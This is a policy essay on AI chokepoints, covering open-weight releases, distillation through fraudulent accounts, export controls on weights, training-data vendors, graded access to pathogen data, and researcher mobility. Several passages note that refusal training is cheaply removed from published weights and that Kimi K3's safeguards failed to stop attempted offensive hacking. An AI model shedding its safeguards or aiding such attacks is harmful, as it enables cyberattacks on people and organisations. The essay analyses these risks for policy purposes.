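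For a government worried about cyberattacks, a model's hacking skill matters more than its general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. The two studies used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened again.

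All these figures compare models that the public can use. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the true frontier is further ahead.

### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI explains that publishing the weights permanently gives up these options, because anyone can copy the file, share it and run it unmonitored. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few protections that remain in the published weights, and it is often easy to reverse, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed. CAISI likewise concluded that someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, though a user may be able to train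 the model on it later.

The only time to act is therefore before the weights are published, and that period can be short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that date. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this result overstates what the model could do against a well-run company.

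Open-weight models are also useful to many people. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can change or withdraw a model they rely on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

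Attackers have the same access, though. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would protect users against these attacks, but nobody can take GLM-5.3 away from attackers.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the closed model to grade its own model's work. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic and other American developers object when competitors use false accounts to distil the developers' models, against the terms of use.

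In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month, according to Just Security, a website on law and security. The numbers had grown a great deal by September, when Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies. The table combines the February figures with later ones from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

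| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 (for May to July) | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 (for May to July) | Over 151 million |

Moonshot allegedly got some of its data by forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's replies as Kimi's. This is harder to spot than a large number of artificial questions, because the requests come from real people.

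Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on them, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. But three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) make a similar accusation in a joint advisory of September 2026, which names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. That claim goes further than the evidence in the table, which shows how much the companies copied but not how much the copying helped them.

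A limit on outgoing data can't stop distillation, because answers are what an AI company sells. If each of Alibaba's exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, all 151 million would total about 600 gigabytes over three months. The company has to look for suspicious customers instead. At the peak, Alibaba's operators allegedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account, which is a lot for one person. They could have spread the requests over more accounts, and Anthropic describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

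### How far the copy falls short

Distillation trains another model on the original's outputs and doesn't reproduce its weights. The copier still needs a model of its own to train and the chips to train it on, which is why Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. The copy also doesn't learn the answers to requests the original refuses.

Kimi K3 may be an example. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models in general ability at its release. In an evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models gained full control of the target, the most serious kind of attack, on 20 of 41 tasks, while K3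 did so on none.

The Decoder suggests one reason is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. The evaluators had switched those filters off when they tested the American models. If this explanation is right, filters that stop customers from misusing a model also stop competitors from copying its most dangerous skills.

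The hypothesis is good, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody has established how much of K3 came from Claude, and a developer with too few chips to let its model practise hacking would get similar results. The protection would also be temporary, because Chinese developers can train their models to hack in other ways, and GLM-5.3 was only about half a year behind.

### Releasing a model to a few

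A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. UK AISI says the model's jump in hacking ability is among the largest it has seen.

Restricting Mythos to a few known organisations seems to have kept distillers out. According to The Next Web, all the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in September targeted its generally available models. Anthropic might have missed one against Mythos, but a few known organisations are much easier to watch than millions of customers.

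The organisations Anthropic selected had about two months before everyone else could use a similar model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had about seven months before anyone could download a model with a higher general score. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and by Raschka's figures it scored higher than Fable 5 on general ability. The lead may be longer in hacking. A bank with a large security team can do a lot in that time, but a small hospital that Anthropic didn't select has to start later.

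### The export rule for weights

The US government has tried to control weights by law only once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added entry 4E091 to its list of controlled goods. The entry would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the wider rule that contained the entry, according to GAO. That month the new head of BIS told his staff not to enforce the rule, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The entry remained until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed it in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

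Such a control could have worked on an honest company that wanted to run its model in a foreign data centre, because BIS could have made good security a condition of the licence. It would have added little protection against theft, because thieves would not apply for a licence. A company could also have avoided the control by publishing the weights, since the entry covered only closed models.

The threshold was a poor guide to ability too. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the entry wouldn't have covered them. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. By those estimates, the entry would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of ability. Moonshot's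 Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 and took about a ninetieth as many operations to train.

US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would have had little effect by itself, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American one. If China alone stopped its companies from publishing weights, the best new open-weight models would be about three months behind where they would otherwise be.

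### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government had tried to control the export of software before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, which soon spread over the internet to other countries. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters exported the source code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

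Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court ruled that source code is speech, which the US constitution protects, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but did not settle whether the constitution protects source code as speech.

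Companies could meanwhile export products with short keys, normally up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In January 1997 another graduate student used about 250 university workstations to try possible values, and found a key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow exports with 56-bit keys, on condition that companies planned a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government stopped restricting exports by key length and let companies export most retail products after a single review.

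Published model weights are about as hard to control as the encryption program PGP was, because nobody can recall them and foreign developers offer their own. Limits also go out of date. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys became too weak to protect anyone, and a dangerous model can now be trained with fewer operations than the 10²⁶ limit.

Unpublished weights differ from encryption software such as PGP. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics and run it on a home computer, whereas a leading model is very expensive to train and needs dozens of chips to run. Weights are also too large to print in a book, since a trillion of them, at a thousand numbers to a page, would fill a billion pages. Bernstein's argument is harder to make for weights as well, because the appeal judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and programmers don't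 read weights for that purpose.

American software companies fought the controls in the 1990s because they were losing foreign sales. A developer of closed models sells its models' answers and already wants to keep its weights secret, so a law requiring it to guard them would meet less resistance. Such a law would be most useful above SL3, where protecting weights against a foreign state costs more than a company would choose to spend.

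## Specialised data

Datasets, like model weights, are easy to copy and impossible to recall once public. They differ in how many people already have them and how much they would cost to recreate. General text, such as web pages, is widely available. Practice tasks that experts have written for AI models are scarcer, and a few companies sell them. Some scientific data is scarcer still, especially measurements that link changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour.

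### How much better data is worth

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much of algorithmic progress comes from better data. They trained models using different combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 (12 × 3.7).

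The largest training runs in these experiments used only 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could do in about seven hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times as large. Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less at that scale. A small model has little room for what it learns, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Many of the better recipes were also valuable mainly because they let developers use far more chips in one training run, which a small test can't measure.

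A 44-fold gain over six years is about 1.9-fold a year, well below the sixfold estimate for leading models. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small models gain least from new methods. The experiment is good evidence that data matters a great deal, but a poor guide to the size of its effect in leading models.

General text still can't serve as a chokepoint, because anyone can download the public collections, nobody can list who has, and one web page can usually replace another. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers used software to select the most useful pages. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) describes the open web as a largely exhausted source of training data, so developers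 now compete for data they can't collect from websites.

### Practice tasks from expert vendors

Much of this newer data consists of "environments", pieces of software in which a model practises a job and a grader checks the result. In one example from Epoch AI, the model has to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a correct solution. Building good environments takes people who know the job. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruited 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience to build one set of simulated firms, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026).

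By one industry count that Dagher cites, four American companies have more than 75% of this market. If they had equal shares of exactly 75%, they would contribute

4 × 0.1875² × 10,000 ≈ 1,406

points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for firms. Counted as one country, they would contribute 0.75² × 10,000 = 5,625. The US government could therefore reach most of the market with one rule.

The vendors' sales are also fairly easy to trace because they have few customers. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers. An inspector could read the contracts. But a delivered environment is a file, and it can also leak from the vendor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a security breach.

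Virtually no American law restricts sales of this data to Chinese AI developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That figure covers all labelling work, and nobody has separated out the spending on environments. One vendor got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, according to Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026). Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor nevertheless plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese customers.

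Dagher wants the Justice Department to extend a rule that already stops companies from selling Americans' personal data to China in bulk. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owned every other customer and how that customer planned to use the data. Publicly available datasets would be exempt. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) makes the more modest proposal that BIS monitor the vendors and foreign investment in them.

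Chinese developers would have several substitutes for American vendors. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an Australian company, already serves them, and that AI companies have sometimes cut their spending on such vendors. *Global data empires* (Wu et al., 2025) found that Chinese companies label data themselves or send the work to smaller inland cities. Distilling an American model also gives them some of the same expertise indirectly. Dagher replies that China's own data industry is immature, and that building environments would use up scarce chips and skilled labour. He is probably right that a ban would raise Chinese developers' costs and slow them down, but nobody has measured how much of their recent progress came from American vendors.

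A ban would also do more to protect a commercial lead than to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the known examples teach office work, and being good at spreadsheets does not make a model dangerous. Programming tasks are a partial exception, since they can also make a model better at finding flaws in software.

### Data about dangerous viruses

Biological data matters more to a government that is worried about a particular ability. Some AI models learn from genetic sequences or proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Like AlphaFold 2, they may need too little training compute for controls on chips to catch them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that computing power and code for such models are widely available, while new data is expensive to produce and takes expertise. If so, it is better to control the data than the computing power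 or code.

Genetic sequences are plentiful. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained on 9 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code, according to NVIDIA. But a sequence does not show what each of its parts does. Scientists usually have to run experiments to learn how a change in a virus affects its behaviour. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

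While a new set of measurements is held only by the laboratory that made it, the data is highly traceable and has a single supplier. Both advantages disappear once the laboratory posts it online. It is harder to tell whether an actor could do without the data, and the best evidence comes from developers who deliberately left data out.

### What models lose when developers leave data out

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The resulting model did poorly at predictions about viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a model of proteins, also did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers left out viral proteins. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with one of the scientists behind the proposed data controls, adds that both families of models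 kept their useful abilities.

Further training partly reversed the loss in Evo 2. Some members of Bloomfield's team trained the model on data of the kind its developers had excluded. It became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen, and at a more practical prediction about a human virus. These prediction tests do not show that the model could design a working virus, but they do show that excluding data gives limited protection when the model's weights and the excluded data are both public.

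O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a more durable result with language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, and filtered out documents on biology that someone might misuse. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, and their general abilities showed no decline.

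The filtered models still lacked most of the excluded knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is still not very much. It is about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens the models were originally trained on.

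O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker would run short of good data before running short of computing power. The harmless collection of documents and questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But they don't know how much of it an attacker would need. Their models were also small and weak by current standards, so the result may not apply to leading models.

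When the relevant information appeared in the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. A model that can search the web can therefore make up for what it never learned, if the information is online. The Evo 2 and *Deep Ignorance* results are not directly comparable, since one concerns genetic sequences and the other facts in English, but in both cases the protection depends on how easily outsiders can get the missing data.

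### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Governments have tried once before to keep results of this kind out of print. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that he had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A second team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had done similar work. An American advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving the most sensitive details out of both papers, then reversed itself in March 2012, as *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017) recounts.

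CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that on 7 March the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. In effect, the government was treating a scientific paper as a dual-use good. Scientists called this censorship, but according to slides published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), officials saw the licence as the only legal instrument they had.

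Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison. He then applied for one under protest, and the government approved the paper in April 2012. Kawaoka's study appeared in early May, and Fouchier's came out later.

Erasmus went to court over whether a government may require a licence to publish research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeal judges thought the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had asked for a licence and got one. The question therefore remained unsettled. The licence requirement covers applied research but not fundamental research, and a study like Fouchier's could plausibly count as either.

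The licence delayed one paper by weeks and kept nothing secret. It came too late to do much more, because Fouchier had already finished the experiments, written the paper and described the work in public. Officials could only approve the paper or start a dispute over academic freedom.

### Graded access to new data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose making the decision earlier. A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Their proposal has five "biosecurity data levels", which the table outlines.

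| Level | New data it covers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users with managed access, which leaves a record |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans behave | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
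| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural viruses | Users who have passed screening beforehand |

At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay inside a secure computing system. Researchers would send their programs to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay inside as well. Users would never receive a file they could copy, which avoids the main weakness of data as a chokepoint. But training a large model inside such a system would take far more chips than existing systems have, and someone would have to pay for them.

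Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the researchers endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. This means the researchers supported the idea, but not necessarily these five levels. A version of the proposal also appeared in the journal Science as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026).

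The Cognitive Revolution estimates that the levels would restrict about 1% of biological data. The rules would not cover data that is already public, which includes many of the sequences at level 1. Evo 2's developers had to filter such sequences out, and anyone else can add them back. Fewer measurements at the higher levels are public, so new rules would have more to protect there.

### The cost to science

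Restricting data slows down honest researchers, who vastly outnumber the dangerous ones. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which control access to people's genetic data, can take months to decide on a request and give scientists almost no way to appeal. They propose guaranteed deadlines, an independent board to write the rules, and appeals to a neutral body, though a real agency might not meet the deadlines.

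Delay would do the most harm in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. The proposal lifts the restrictions for any pathogen behind a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. That should cover most of an epidemic, but not the days before anyone recognises the outbreak, when quick sharing may help most. An automatic trigger, such as a declaration by any national health agency, would reduce the problem.

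The benefit would start small and grow. If the world's stock of measurements at levels 3 and 4 doubled every two years, rules that began today would cover half of it after two years and seven eighths after six. The older data would still be public, and might be all that a model needs.

Models might also stop needing the measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data close to the ability it is learning, but they note that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If that approach also works for dangerous abilities, the levels would protect the wrong data. The rules would also need to bind laboratories in every country with a large biology industry, because if one laboratory posts its results openly, everyone can use them. This would be hard to achieve, although far fewer laboratories do this work than own AI chips.

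Restricting data seems worthwhile at levels 3 and 4, where few scientists need the data and much of it does not exist yet. It seems hard to justify at level 1, where it would burden many ordinary biologists to protect the kind of sequences anyone can already download.

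## Trained people and know-how

Skilled people are easy to identify, because they publish papers, hold passports and appear on payrolls, but it is very hard to stop them from taking their knowledge elsewhere. A laboratory can lock up its data but not what its scientists learned while producing it. AI developers and chipmakers have the same problem with their engineers.

### How many people it takes

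Nobody keeps a list of everyone who could build a leading model, but author lists give some idea of how many people it takes. Stanford University's Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on the seven main papers DeepSeek had published by April 2026. Only 31 of them worked on all seven. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of whom worked in marketing or design. A leading model therefore seems to take a few hundred people, of whom a few dozen know the whole project.

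The people who have run large training projects come from a far larger pool. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520. Most of them have never run such a project, but many could learn.

Making advanced chips takes more people. TSMC employs more than 80,000, and each engineer knows only a small part of the process. Even so, one experienced manager can save a rival a lot of time. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, which has since reached the 7-nanometre generation. SMIC also needed foreign machines and thousands of other engineers, so its progress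 wasn't due to Liang alone.

### Where they work

The usual way to count top researchers is to look at who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Economist traced the careers of almost 4,000 authors of papers from the 2025 conference, copying a method that the think tank MacroPolo had used for 2019 and 2022. The table combines its results with those in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

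| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | 51% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Stayed in China, of those with a Chinese first degree | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The two largest countries alone contribute

10,000 × (0.37² + 0.32²) ≈ 2,390

points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which makes talent a highly concentrated input by the American standard. But the two countries are rivals, and each has plenty of researchers of its own, so neither can cut the other off. Employers are more varied. The four most common affiliations in 2025 were Tsinghua University, Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

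These counts probably overstate China's position in leading models. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little.

### Who stays and who leaves

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost about 2.3% of the group a year. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%, which is still high.

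Other figures look worse for the United States. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The two results are compatible, because people who had settled in the United States by 2019 had more reason to stay than recent graduates.

The number of AI specialists moving to the country has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The underlying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the drop could come from more people leaving. The data also leave out researchers in China.

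The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. This is weak evidence of a general exodus, since a Chinese company's staff will mostly be people who chose China. It is more telling that 145 of the 271 authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside Chinese institutions, so no American visa rule could have affected them.

But a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot now makes the best open-weight model.

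### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends on it, so the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If all the weapons laboratories closed and the last designers died without training successors, textbooks would preserve the physics, but a later generation would have to rediscover much of the craft.

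Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. The basic idea was clear before the laboratory opened, but practical jobs that had looked simple turned out to be hard. The first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

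The Soviet Union then tried to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing skill explains only part of the delay.

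Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They succeeded, which seems to suggest that such experience is unnecessary, but they only produced a design on paper, and Los Alamos had run into most of its trouble when it tried to build things. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a crude bomb might be easier to make, and that engineers can learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power.

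Biological weapons provide better evidence that money can't replace skill. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so hands-on experience matters even more. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2015) recounts that the Soviet programme had lavish funding, but its leaders kept institutes apart for secrecy, so scientists couldn't learn from each other. The earlier American programme encouraged its scientists to mix. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) describes similar obstacles in South Africa's programme and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. A ban that drives a programme into hiding can therefore slow it even if inspectors never find it.

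According to George Mason University (2024), she has also argued that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools demand new expertise. That view became harder to hold a year later, when several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

Training an AI model depends less on tacit knowledge than making a virus does, because much of the work is written down as code, which runs the same way for anyone who copies it. Some of the skill is hard to transfer, as DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei's chips suggests. But a skill disappears only when people stop practising it, and hundreds of people in both the United States and China train AI models every day.

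### Licences for conversations and for work

Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States, even in conversation, is exporting it to that person's country and may need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents and published research. It works reasonably well for large companies, which know their employees' nationalities and can restrict access to files. It does little about what an employee remembers after changing jobs, and it doesn't apply to most methods for training language models, because they are not on the control list. When BIS expanded its controls on AI chips in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports of the related technology.

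In October 2022 BIS had gone further by requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American product or technology was involved. Almost immediately, American toolmakers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

The rule worked quickly because it made Americans at Chinese chip companies choose between their jobs and their legal safety. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of listed Chinese chip companies. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship and stayed. In 2023 BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries, though separate controls on equipment still applied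 to those companies. The rule deprived Chinese factories of experienced people, but it could do so only once, and it didn't cover the Chinese engineers those people had already trained. Former ASML employees who are Chinese citizens can also work on China's EUV prototype without violating the rule.

### China's travel limits

Chinese rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the authorities ban citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who break the law abroad can lose the right to travel for six months to three years after they return. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

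China had already been informally restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year, according to a Bloomberg report of 28 September. Some executives' spouses and children now need permission too, even for short trips, and having family at home gives an employee a strong reason to come back.

An exit ban is the most direct way to withhold talent, and a state with China's police powers can enforce it. But it can't stop an engineer from talking to a foreign colleague online, and it punishes many people who had no plan to leave. Most democracies could not copy it without violating their citizens' right to travel. Bloomberg pointed out that ambitious researchers may now leave early in their careers, before the state considers them important enough to stop.

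### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Western governments tried a gentler method after the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of weapons scientists lost their income. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed. The centres paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and eventually supported tens of thousands of people.

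Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq, but those who had received Western grants were less likely to. This is encouraging, though the survey measured stated intentions, and scientists who win grants may have better prospects at home anyway. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* discusses where newer nuclear programmes found their staff if they were not recruiting former Soviet weapons designers. Some trained their own, which grants to Russian scientists could not have prevented.

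The money also reached many people who posed little risk. In 2007 GAO found that more than half of the scientists paid by a related US Department of Energy programme claimed no weapons experience. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

Grants worked partly because Russian scientists were so poor that a modest salary could change their plans. AI researchers have much better offers. One Chinese recruitment scheme, the Qiming Plan, pays more than $100,000 a year, plus research money and help with housing. American companies pay their best people far more. A government could still use grants to keep a few specialists in dangerous biology in safe jobs, because salaries in that field are lower and fewer employers compete for staff.

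### The cost of keeping people out

Restrictions on foreign researchers can drive talent to the country they are meant to hold back. The best-known case is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials took away his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of being a communist, then let him go to China in 1955, where he led the missile programme.

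Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that cutting educational ties with China weakens American talent more than it harms China. The figures support him. Among the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, almost nine stayed at American institutions for each one who left for China. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China. If all of them moved to China, the American share of authors would fall from 32% to 21%, and China's would rise from 37% to 48%. No plausible policy would drive all of them out, but losing even a fraction of them would hurt the United States more than keeping a few methods secret might help it.

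The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. By contrast, ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) recommends a special visa category for foreign AI researchers.

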